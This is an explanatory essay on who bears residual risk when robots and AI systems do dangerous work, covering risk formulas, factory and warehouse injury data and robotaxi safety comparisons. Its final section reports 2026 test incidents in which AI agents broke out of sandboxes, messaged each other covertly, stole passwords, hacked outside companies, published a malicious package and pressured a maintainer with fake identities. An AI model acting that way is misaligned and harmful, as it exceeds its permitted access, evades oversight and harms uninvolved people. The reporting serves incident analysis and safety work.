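# Who bears the remaining risk when AI systems do dangerous work for people

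## What residual risk is and who can bear it

When a robot or other AI system does a dangerous job in place of a person, some danger usually remains. Engineers and regulators use the term "residual risk" for the risk that is left after the available safety measures have been taken. It can fall on the organisation that uses the machine, the people who work near it, or outsiders who had no part in the decision to use it.

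An imagined chemical company has a steel storage tank that has held a toxic solvent. For years, a worker in breathing apparatus climbed inside to check for corrosion. The company now hires an inspection contractor, whose crawling robot photographs the walls and identifies thin patches by itself. The company is the principal, the party for whom the system does the task. Its worker now stays outside, but the vapour is as poisonous as before and the robot's motor might ignite it. A thin patch that the robot misses could also give way once the company has refilled the tank, and there is a street of houses beyond the fence.

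### Hazard, risk and what remains

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the vapour in the tank. The British robot standard BS 8611, as quoted by the robotics site Robohub, similarly defines an "ethical hazard" as "a potential source of ethical harm". Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, likewise combines "the probability of an occurrence of harm" with its severity. The American wording may change, since NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's second version in December.

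Neither text requires anyone to multiply the two, although risk analysts commonly do. The practice entered risk analysis with an American reactor safety study of 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). If severity means the number of people killed, then

risk = probability of the accident × deaths if it happens,

which is the statistically expected number of deaths.

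The product is useful for comparing options, but it leaves out a good deal. Suppose an inspection by the worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them, while an inspection by the robot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak that kills fifty people nearby. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so by the formula the robot halves the risk. The encyclopedia uses these same odds, without the tank, to show that the formula leaves no room for the common wish to avoid large disasters even if that means more expected deaths. It also compares a 0.9 chance of death for one person with a 0.01 chance for each of a hundred people. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the formula ranks the near-certain death of one person as the better option. The product also omits who created the risk, with what intentions, and how the danger and the benefits are spread.

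Engineers can work out a familiar component's probability of failure from its service record. For a new type of component, or an inspection robot in its first year, they depend on expert estimates, which need constant revision.

NIST, using the wording of an international standard, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment means whatever an organisation does to reduce the risk. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires both the residual risk "associated with each hazard" and the total residual risk to be acceptable, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

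Sending a robot into the tank treats the risk but leaves the hazard in place. Safety engineers distinguish between eliminating a hazard, which they call inherent safety, and reducing its risk. Replacing the toxic solvent with a harmless one would eliminate the hazard. As long as the toxic solvent stays, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an unforeseen trigger can still cause an accident.

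Added protection may also be weaker than it looks on paper. If a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, multiplying those chances gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail. That figure is valid only if the valves fail independently, and a single fire or a repeated maintenance mistake could disable them all. Other risks come to light only in use. Before car makers introduced airbags on a large scale around 1990, safety engineers had tested them on dummies of many sizes. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly lightly, until engineers learned from real accident data what to change. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers can never entirely remove the risk from robots that keep learning in service, because no method will fully align a robot's behaviour with human values.

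A residual risk means little without something to compare it with. NIST therefore asks for a human baseline, a measure of how people do the job now, but concedes that one is hard to construct because AI systems carry out tasks differently. In the tank case, the baseline matters most to the neighbours. If the worker used to miss one thin patch in twenty and the robot misses one in fifty, both the worker and the neighbours are safer. If the robot misses more than the worker did, the worker is still safer, but the neighbours are at greater risk.

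### What robotics has meant by dangerous work

A dangerous task is one that exposes someone to a serious chance of grave harm, whether that person does the task or lives nearby. Roboticists have long justified their machines with the phrase "dull, dirty, and dangerous", meaning work that people would gladly hand over, but they have seldom defined these words. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous* (Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 919 peer-reviewed publications from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 25 of them (2.7%) defined any of the three words, and 80 (8.7%) named a job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. Others named tasks as broad as "space exploration" or "home care" without explaining what made them dangerous.

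The count suggests that the usual safety argument for robots has rested largely on intuition about which work is dangerous and to whom. It does not show that researchers have chosen the wrong jobs for robots, since a researcher can pick a dangerous task without defining "dangerous."

Nakajima and colleagues take a firmer definition from social science, where dangerous work means occupations or tasks that lead to injury or a risk of harm. Statisticians mostly measure it by counting occupational injuries per 10,000 workers. By that measure, refuse collectors in the United States have 3.6 times the national average rate of injury and illness.

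Such figures need care, because some studies estimate that official databases miss up to 70% of occupational injuries. Workers may be afraid to tell a supervisor or unable to afford time off, and many reporting systems count only injuries that lead to time off. Others get treatment outside the workers' compensation system or never connect an illness with their job. A company that chose tasks to automate from injury records alone could miss some of the most dangerous ones, and Nakajima and colleagues think robots may have more to offer where under-reporting is likely. They also warn against ranking occupations on a single year's figures. There are so few elephant trainers that a handful of deaths in one year would make theirs look like one of the deadliest jobs, though in most years none die at work.

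Injury rates per worker also leave out everyone who is not at work, and better reporting would not change that. Once the robot has replaced the worker in the tank, the inspection may add no injuries to the statistics, and a resident hospitalized by a leak will not be counted either.

### Exposure, payment and answerability

The word "bear" is also confusing, because an organisation can be ready to bear a risk even though other people will suffer the injuries. NIST writes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities", but the same chapter defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives".

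Bearing a risk can mean being exposed to the harm, paying for it, or being answerable for it, and these can fall on different people. Suppose the robot reports a thin wall as sound, the plant manager relies on the report and refills the tank, and the wall later splits. A resident breathes the vapour and is left with permanent lung damage. The contractor's insurer pays the compensation, because the contractor had promised the company to cover any loss from a faulty inspection. The manager is answerable for refilling the tank and has to explain that decision to the resident and the regulator.

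Of the three, payment is the easiest to transfer. Before the robot entered the tank, the contractor and its insurer had agreed on who would pay. No contract could have transferred the resident's lung damage to someone else, and without another payer the resident would have had to pay the medical bills as well.

Answerability needs dividing further. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish accountability, a duty to explain what happened, from blameworthiness, which means others may rightly rebuke you, and from liability, a duty to compensate. The insurer compensates the resident but has done nothing that deserves rebuke. The manager may owe an explanation but deserve no blame, if relying on the report was reasonable at the time.

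### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Those three senses describe what happens when a risk turns into a loss. Judging whether someone should have taken the risk at all requires looking at the role each person had beforehand. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts the people concerned into decision-makers, beneficiaries and those exposed to the risk. One person can hold several of these roles, and part of Hansson's method is to look for ethically problematic combinations.

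A mountaineer climbing alone for pleasure makes the decision, gets the benefit and bears the risk. When a worker inspected the tank, the company decided and benefited, while the worker was exposed and benefited through wages. With the robot, the company still decides and benefits. The worker gains too, unless the job disappears along with the danger. The residents are exposed either way, since a human inspector can also miss a thin patch, and nobody asks them in either case. The robot changes their odds of harm, and other people chose to use it mainly for other reasons.

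Douglas and colleagues apply the same roles to AI. People who are exposed to a risk but cannot decide about it depend on those who can. This puts them in danger of what political theorists call domination, which means being subject to someone else's decisions without having a say in them. One example is the robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers. The passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, while a cyclist in the next lane did not choose it and gains nothing. Douglas and colleagues hold the developer accountable to both. When the people affected by a risk gain nothing from it, their account also counts as beneficiaries those who would bear the cost of preventing it, such as a company that saves money by skipping a second inspection.

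### The parties in an AI deployment

In most real deployments, several firms are involved with one machine, so "the company" is a simplification. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parties who might be liable or suffer a loss when an AI agent causes harm. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over several steps toward a given goal. The inspection robot fits that description, so the list also applies to the tank example.

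| Party | What it does | In the tank case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model that plans and chooses tools | The firm whose model interprets the photographs |
| Tool provider | Supplies tools that the agent can use | The supplier of a database of safe wall thicknesses |
| Platform provider | Offers a platform for building agents | The cloud service on which the robot's software was built |
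| System provider | Builds the agent | The robot maker |
| Deployer | Puts the agent to work in its own business | The inspection contractor |
| End user | Uses the agent as an individual | The technician who sends the robot in |
| Third party | Feels the effects from outside | The resident |

The chemical company has no row of its own because it is the contractor's customer. If it had bought the robot and run the inspection itself, it would have been both deployer and principal. IMDA treats the categories as archetypes and notes that one organisation can fill several. The word "developer" on its own usually covers both the firm that trains the model and the firm that builds the machine.

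The length of the list matters because the parties on it know and control different things. The model developer can shape how the model behaves but knows little about where others will use it, while the contractor knows the tank but can do little about the model. They may also measure risk differently, and NIST warns that a developer may not disclose how it measured risk.

The robot itself is not on the list. AI agents, in IMDA's words, are "not human or legal persons". A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The AI Act likewise defines a provider or deployer as a human being, a legal person or a public or other body. A robot cannot own anything, so it cannot pay damages, and if it burns inside the tank, its owner bears the loss. Douglas and colleagues also assume that a robot cannot be morally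 responsible for harm, though they acknowledge that philosophers still dispute this. On their view, a robot that overlooks a thin patch can cause a leak without being to blame, just as a storm can wreck a house without being to blame. People and their organisations still bear the lung damage, the bill and the duty to explain.

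## How using a machine changes who gets hurt

Since a machine can make one group safer and another less safe, it helps to work out the expected harm for each group separately, before and after the change:

expected harm = number of tasks × probability of harm per task × severity.

This is the earlier risk formula with the number of tasks added, because customers may order a job more often once a machine makes it cheap.

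### A worked example

Suppose an inspection contractor does 100 tank jobs a year by hand. Each job has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the worker and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a bystander. The contractor then switches to robots. Its staff now face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death per job, because someone still has to set up and repair the machines. Bystanders face 2 in 100,000, because the robots overlook some faults that a person would have noticed. Inspections also become cheaper, and customers order 300 a year. Counting each death as 1, the expected deaths per year are:

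| Group | By hand, 100 jobs | By machine, 300 jobs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers and other staff | 0.010 | 0.003 | 70% lower |
| Bystanders | 0.001 | 0.006 | Six times as high |
| Total | 0.011 | 0.009 | 18% lower |

The staff are much safer and expected deaths fall overall, but bystanders' share of those deaths rises from one-eleventh to two-thirds. Risk displacement means shifting risk from one group to another, whether or not the total falls.

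Bystanders' expected deaths rise sixfold because each job is twice as dangerous to them and there are three times as many jobs. If the contractor had kept to 100 jobs a year, bystanders' expected deaths would only have doubled, and total expected deaths would have fallen by 73%. Bystanders would be no worse off than before only if the contractor did 50 jobs a year or fewer. Above 366 jobs a year, total expected deaths would be higher than when people did the work by hand. The number of jobs is a choice, but a court that asks whether the contractor took enough care over a job seldom asks whether it should have done so many.

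The totals don't show each person's risk, which depends on how many people share it. If five workers shared the 0.01 equally, each had a 1 in 500 chance of dying that year, while 200 residents sharing 0.006 equally each have a 3 in 100,000 chance. The totals also leave out any leaks that the extra inspections prevent. Pedestrians get no such benefit from extra taxi rides, but a resident could be safer with three robot inspections a year than with one by hand, even if each robot inspection is worse.

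### Factory workers

In a factory, the worker who used to do the dangerous part of a job is the most likely to benefit when a machine takes it over. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, looked for this benefit in American injury records from 2005 to 2011, which covered roughly 80,000 employers a year. Because the records did not show which employers had bought robots, the economists estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots by combining the national number of robots per worker in each industry with that industry's share of local jobs in 1990. Companies might buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries, so the economists used robot adoption in nine European countries to isolate the growth that came from better technology.

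Areas where robot exposure was one standard deviation higher, or 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, which is 16% of the average rate. Manufacturing accounted for the improvement. Because the rate is per worker, a smaller workforce alone would not explain the drop. Injury trends between 1996 and 2001 were not linked to the robots that came later, which makes it less likely that these areas were already getting safer for some other reason.

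The improvement was in milder injuries, many of which lead to lighter duties or a transfer. Gihleb and colleagues found no significant change in injuries that kept people off work, although they cite a warning that records of days off may be unreliable. Their result is good evidence that robots reduced injuries in factories, but weak evidence about the grave injuries that make a task dangerous. The records also exclude mines, so the result does not apply to driverless haul trucks.

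Robots may also harm people who never touch one. In the American data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots was associated with about 10% more deaths from drugs or alcohol and 15% more days on which people rated their mental health as poor. Suicides did not change significantly. The economists suspect that pressure on jobs and the fear of losing one caused the increase. They also followed 6,228 people in Germany between 1994 and 2016. Higher exposure there was associated with a 5% lower risk of disability and had no significant effect on mental health, probably because robots had not caused disruptive job losses. Counting harm per task would miss the American deaths, because an overdose would not be recorded as a robot accident.

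### People who work beside the machine

Most industrial robots of that period worked at a distance from people, but somebody has to approach a machine that breaks down. If the inspection robot jams inside the tank, a technician may have to go in and free it, and if the technician collapses, a rescue crew has to follow. They are exposed to the vapour the human inspector used to face, and the robot might also start moving.

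In 2023 a robotic arm in South Korea killed a worker after misidentifying him as a box of vegetables. In the United States, industrial robots killed 41 people between 1992 and 2017, or fewer than two a year, according to the business magazine Raconteur. Private employers there reported more than 5,000 fatal work injuries in 2019, so robots are a small direct cause of death at work. But people and robots are coming into closer contact, and Gihleb and colleagues mention an added risk from collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people.

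A more common harm is the strain of keeping up with the machines. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) summarises their findings. Warehouses with robots had a 40% lower rate of severe injuries (those that made people miss work) but a 77% higher rate of other injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain. The increase was sharpest at busy times such as the winter holidays.

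Whether having fewer severe injuries but more minor ones is an improvement depends on how much worse a severe injury is. If a warehouse began with equal numbers of each, the total number of injuries would rise by nearly a fifth, but total harm would fall slightly if one severe injury counted for as much as two minor ones. An employer that tracked only lost workdays would notice the drop in severe injuries but not the rise in minor ones.

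The three researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People who worked alongside robots found the job less exhausting, but some had to pick two to three times as many items in the same time. If the picking rate doubles, a 77% rise in minor injuries per worker means about 11% fewer injuries per item, so more workers get hurt because they pick so many more items.

In the factory data, milder injuries fell while severe ones stayed level, the reverse of the pattern at Amazon. A likely reason is that factory robots take over repetitive movements such as welding, while warehouse robots take over long walks and heavy lifting but leave the repetitive picking to people.

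Other figures for Amazon conflict. OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* reports a union coalition's calculation that the company's robotic warehouses had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other warehouses. Amazon cites its own 2022 data, which show that robotic sites had lower rates of both recorded injuries and injuries that caused workers to miss work. Both sides have a stake in the answer, and they may not count the same injuries as serious. Their raw comparisons also cannot separate the effect of robots from other differences between warehouses. The university study is more useful because it covers five years and splits injuries by severity, though it too reports an association at a single company.

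### People outside the workplace

A shopping centre cannot fence off a robot the way a factory can. In 2016 a security robot ran over a child in a shopping centre in California. Roberta Nelson Shea, of the robot maker Universal Robots, told Raconteur that the industry still lacked safety devices designed to detect children reliably. A spokesperson for the British standards body BSI also questioned whether current safety data suit public places, because they come from experiments on fit, healthy volunteers of working age. A bump that leaves such a volunteer unhurt might injure a toddler or a frail adult. Nakajima and colleagues point out that even in workplaces, experts set many safety benchmarks with men as the reference, and recent research suggests that these levels could be unsafe for women.

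Machines also fail in situations that people find easy. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, estimates that about 95% of accidents and disengagements with driverless cars happen in situations that are routine for a human driver (quoted in Zipper 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Robotaxis have driven into floodwater and through a police operation where officers had their guns drawn.

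The worst case Zipper describes happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian another 20 feet to the kerb, whereas a human driver in its place would probably have stopped.

Such a case shows that a new kind of injury is possible. To tell whether outsiders are in more danger overall, researchers need crash counts and the distance driven.

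### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes both. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

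| Measure | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes that injured someone and involved a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| The same, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| The same, involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |
| Crashes that set off the car's own airbags, per million miles | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% lower |
| Crashes that set off airbags in any vehicle, per million miles | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% lower |

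Per mile, pedestrians and cyclists are much safer around these cars, unlike the bystanders in the tank example. Waymo gives no separate injury figure for its passengers. The closest substitute is the rate at which the car's own airbags go off, which shows the largest fall in the table.

People in other vehicles seem to have gained less. Subtracting the own-airbag rate from the any-vehicle rate leaves the crashes in which only someone else's airbags went off. There were about 0.24 of these per million miles, against 0.55 for human drivers, a fall of a little over half. The figure is approximate because the two rates cover slightly different sets of cities. Rear-end collisions probably explain part of the gap, since rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the human benchmark, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections.

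An independent study found a similar pattern for crashes overall, but it is too small to settle the question for pedestrians or cyclists. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. About 22% met or might have met that test, including 64 involving driverless Waymos.

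By this method, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower. Only one of the 64 crashes involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists, so the cyclist data were consistent with anything from a 62% lower crash rate to one more than three times as high. The company's own analysis is better evidence on cyclists because it covers over five times the distance, and outsiders can download the data to check it. In the independent study, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

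### Disputes over the human baseline

Critics object that Waymos and human drivers use different roads. Liu told Zipper in January 2026 that the comparison was unfair because Waymos had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo partly addresses this by leaving freeways out of both sides of its comparison and giving more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But it cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that almost half of the Waymo crashes took place on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. No one had the mileage figures by speed limit needed to correct for this.

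The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider it a legitimate one, and using it measures how robotaxis affect the roads as they are. Attentive, sober drivers would be a higher standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the human-driven cars appears to matter less. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million Waymo miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

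Empty cars complicate the comparison for occupants. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California was without passengers. If the car has one passenger the rest of the time, it carries half a person on average. An ordinary taxi with the same pattern of trips carries one and a half people on average, because the driver is always there. Koopman would expect a third as much harm to occupants even if the robotaxi drove no better. Taking the driver out of the car protects a worker in a dangerous job, but it doesn't make cyclists any safer.

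Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Empty cars cannot explain the whole improvement, because airbags go off with or without passengers and the injury figures include people outside the car.

It is also unclear how much of the safety record is due to remote staff, who advise the car in unusual situations. Missy Cummings, who directs the robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company cannot claim its cars are safe without disclosing what its remote staff do. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry practice. The results also cannot be extended to other companies, because most of Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing about their mileage.

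Nobody can yet reliably compare the death rates of self-driving cars and human drivers. When Zipper wrote in January 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they had directly caused. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, so Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that Waymo's death rate per mile was higher than average. But the national rate would give about 1.6 deaths over that distance, and the difference between 1.6 and two is too small to show whether Waymo's rate is really higher. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

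The distance has more than doubled since then, but Waymo still considers it too short to give a separate figure for deaths. In August 2026, after the period Waymo's data cover, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

### More trips

All these figures are per mile, so they measure the probability of harm per task but not the number of tasks. Zipper expects robotaxis to increase driving because passengers can work or listen to music and the cars travel empty between rides. If driverless cars had 20% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers but total driving grew by 30%, there would be 4% more crashes (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

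Waymo replies that crashes would rise overall only if it increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. The actual threshold is much higher, which strengthens Waymo's case. If robotaxis did all the driving and had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, total driving would have to reach about five and a half times its present level before injury crashes increased. With the 30% growth in Zipper's example, injury crashes would fall by 77%.

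Whether a fleet that does only part of the driving reduces injuries depends on which trips it replaces. Waymo's cars have about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers, so the fleet reduces injury crashes if more than about 18 of every 100 miles it drives replace human driving. Suppose 50 of those 100 miles carry no passengers, and two-thirds of the passengers on the rest would otherwise have walked or taken the train. Only about 17 miles then replace human driving, and injury crashes rise slightly.

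This simple calculation ignores the empty miles that human ride-hailing drivers also cover. Counting them would make the result more favourable to robotaxis. On present figures, injury crashes would probably still fall unless a large majority of passengers had switched from trains, buses or walking. No one can work out the corresponding share for deaths until the death rate per mile is known.

### One fault in many copies

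A thousand human drivers mostly make mistakes at different times, but a thousand cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 3,000 robotaxis has a 1 in 3,000 chance of stalling at an intersection on any given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car blocks an intersection each day and traffic goes around it. If a shared fault causes all the stalls, almost every day passes without one, but about once every eight years all 3,000 cars stall together. The average number of stalls is the same in both cases, but an ambulance would have much more trouble getting through on the day every car stalls.

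On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and many Waymos froze in place, jamming major intersections. Software updates can also introduce a fault into a whole fleet at once. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, meaning they should restart their safety statistics from zero. Pooling years of data provides a large enough sample to analyse, but much of that data comes from software that is no longer in use.

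Shared software also lets a company correct every car at once, if the correction works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its robotaxis had been driving past stopped school buses. In Atlanta and Austin, they had passed buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out. On November 6, 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported incidents came after November 17, 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software. The company's recall filing listed no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the danger to children getting off those buses.

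## AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that AI agents under test had broken into outside companies' computer systems. Most of these agents were meant to work in sealed test environments where they could not reach outsiders, unlike robotaxis, which have to share the road with strangers. The harm was copied data, stolen passwords and a great deal of repair work.

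### Why developers run these tests

A model that can find security flaws can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Before releasing a model, developers therefore test how well it can attack computers and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common exercise called capture the flag, in which the tester hides secret information, the "flag", on a machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking in released models so that they can measure the most the model can do.

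The developer learns about its product before selling it, and the public benefits if the safeguards improve as a result. Anthropic also uses outside testing firms, which offer more varied scenarios and an independent view. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs its own tests on several companies' models.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that included 198 no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models ran as agents with no direct internet access, but they could download software through an internal server. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck on their tasks exploited previously unknown flaws in that server to reach the internet, and also used the server to leave messages for one another.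 They then looked for the answers on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also collected passwords and access keys, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets on its platform. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the flag but kept going because they expected the grading software to check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

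Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by AI agents of unknown origin, which the company had reported to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On July 19 an alert about suspicious activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20, a week after the main intrusion, and told the public a day later.

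OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, on-call staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. The agents then overloaded the software server, which crashed on July 4. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests three days later. The company already used software to monitor models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

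Hugging Face's own staff did most of the repairs, working around the clock with outside specialists. They closed the flaws, replaced stolen passwords and rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance. The agents had scattered code from the test across the servers, and staff rebuilt any system where they could not tell that code from malicious code. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so it used a freely downloadable model. OpenAI had switched off such filters for its own agents. Some of the work also fell to users, whom Hugging Face advised to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

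OpenAI also bore costs. Its agents had read 956 secrets stored on the company's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the company had to rebuild part of its research infrastructure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing time OpenAI had spent on the investigation by early August was worth $4 million to $15 million.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish a full record of the agents' actions and to provide $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had publicly committed to neither by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The computing power was meant to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, so even providing all of it would not have compensated the company for its own losses. OpenAI helped with the post-mortem and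 gave Hugging Face access to a programme for security teams, but its August summary mentions no payment.

By late July, OpenAI (2026) had found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data, and was notifying the services' owners. One agent took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Agents also used Hugging Face's stolen keys to download a private file from a user's account. Some account holders had left passwords exposed on the internet, and the Modal customer's application required no login. Those lapses made the agents' work easier, but the owners had not agreed to take part in a test.

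### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Starting on July 23, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents across six runs. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. All four took place in test environments built by an outside firm, Irregular. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

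| Model | What it did to outsiders | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with nearly the same name. Took passwords and reached several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. | In the most aggressive run, the company's system stopped responding |
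| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. Used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's live database. | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 addresses after its assigned target shut down, then broke into a company's systems and downloaded files. | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
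| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's system, weakened its settings and read one person's personal information. | The model used up its computing allowance |

Anthropic notified the first three organisations on July 27. The two it could initially reach had not detected anything, although the earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic did not contact the organisation in the fourth incident until at least six months after it happened. Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords within days, but these organisations knew of no reason to replace theirs. Their users were even less likely to find out, because they depended on organisations that did not know about the incidents.

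The figure of 15 systems probably overstates the number of victims, because Anthropic concluded in September that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolation to check them. Only one is known to have leaked a password. The software library's defences removed the package after about an hour. Anthropic helped the organisations it had reached to repair the damage, though its July account, like OpenAI's, mentions no payment.

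The break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from a single scenario whose invented company had the same name as a real one, so one poor choice of name caused most of them. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no further case as serious as these four.

### The British, Meta and Google cases

In the British case, the testers had connected the agents to the internet on purpose. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press one of its maintainers to approve the change, but the maintainer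 refused.

AISI found no resulting harm. It alerted GitHub, where the agent had acted, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind and notify users. Even so, strangers had to fend off an attack without knowing that it came from a government test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases only their vigilance stopped the attack.

Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave it internet access (Reuters, *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, 2026). A spokesperson named the partner as Irregular, which had also built Anthropic's test environments (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). The model changed the hacked company's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity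 Testing*. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Disputes over the cause

One explanation is that people set the tests up badly. The agents' task was to attack a target, and in Anthropic's tests they were told that they could not reach the real internet and were given no limits on where to look. On July 30, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the agent, and alignment is how well a model's conduct matches its developers' intentions. Meta blamed a configuration error. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such errors "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose.

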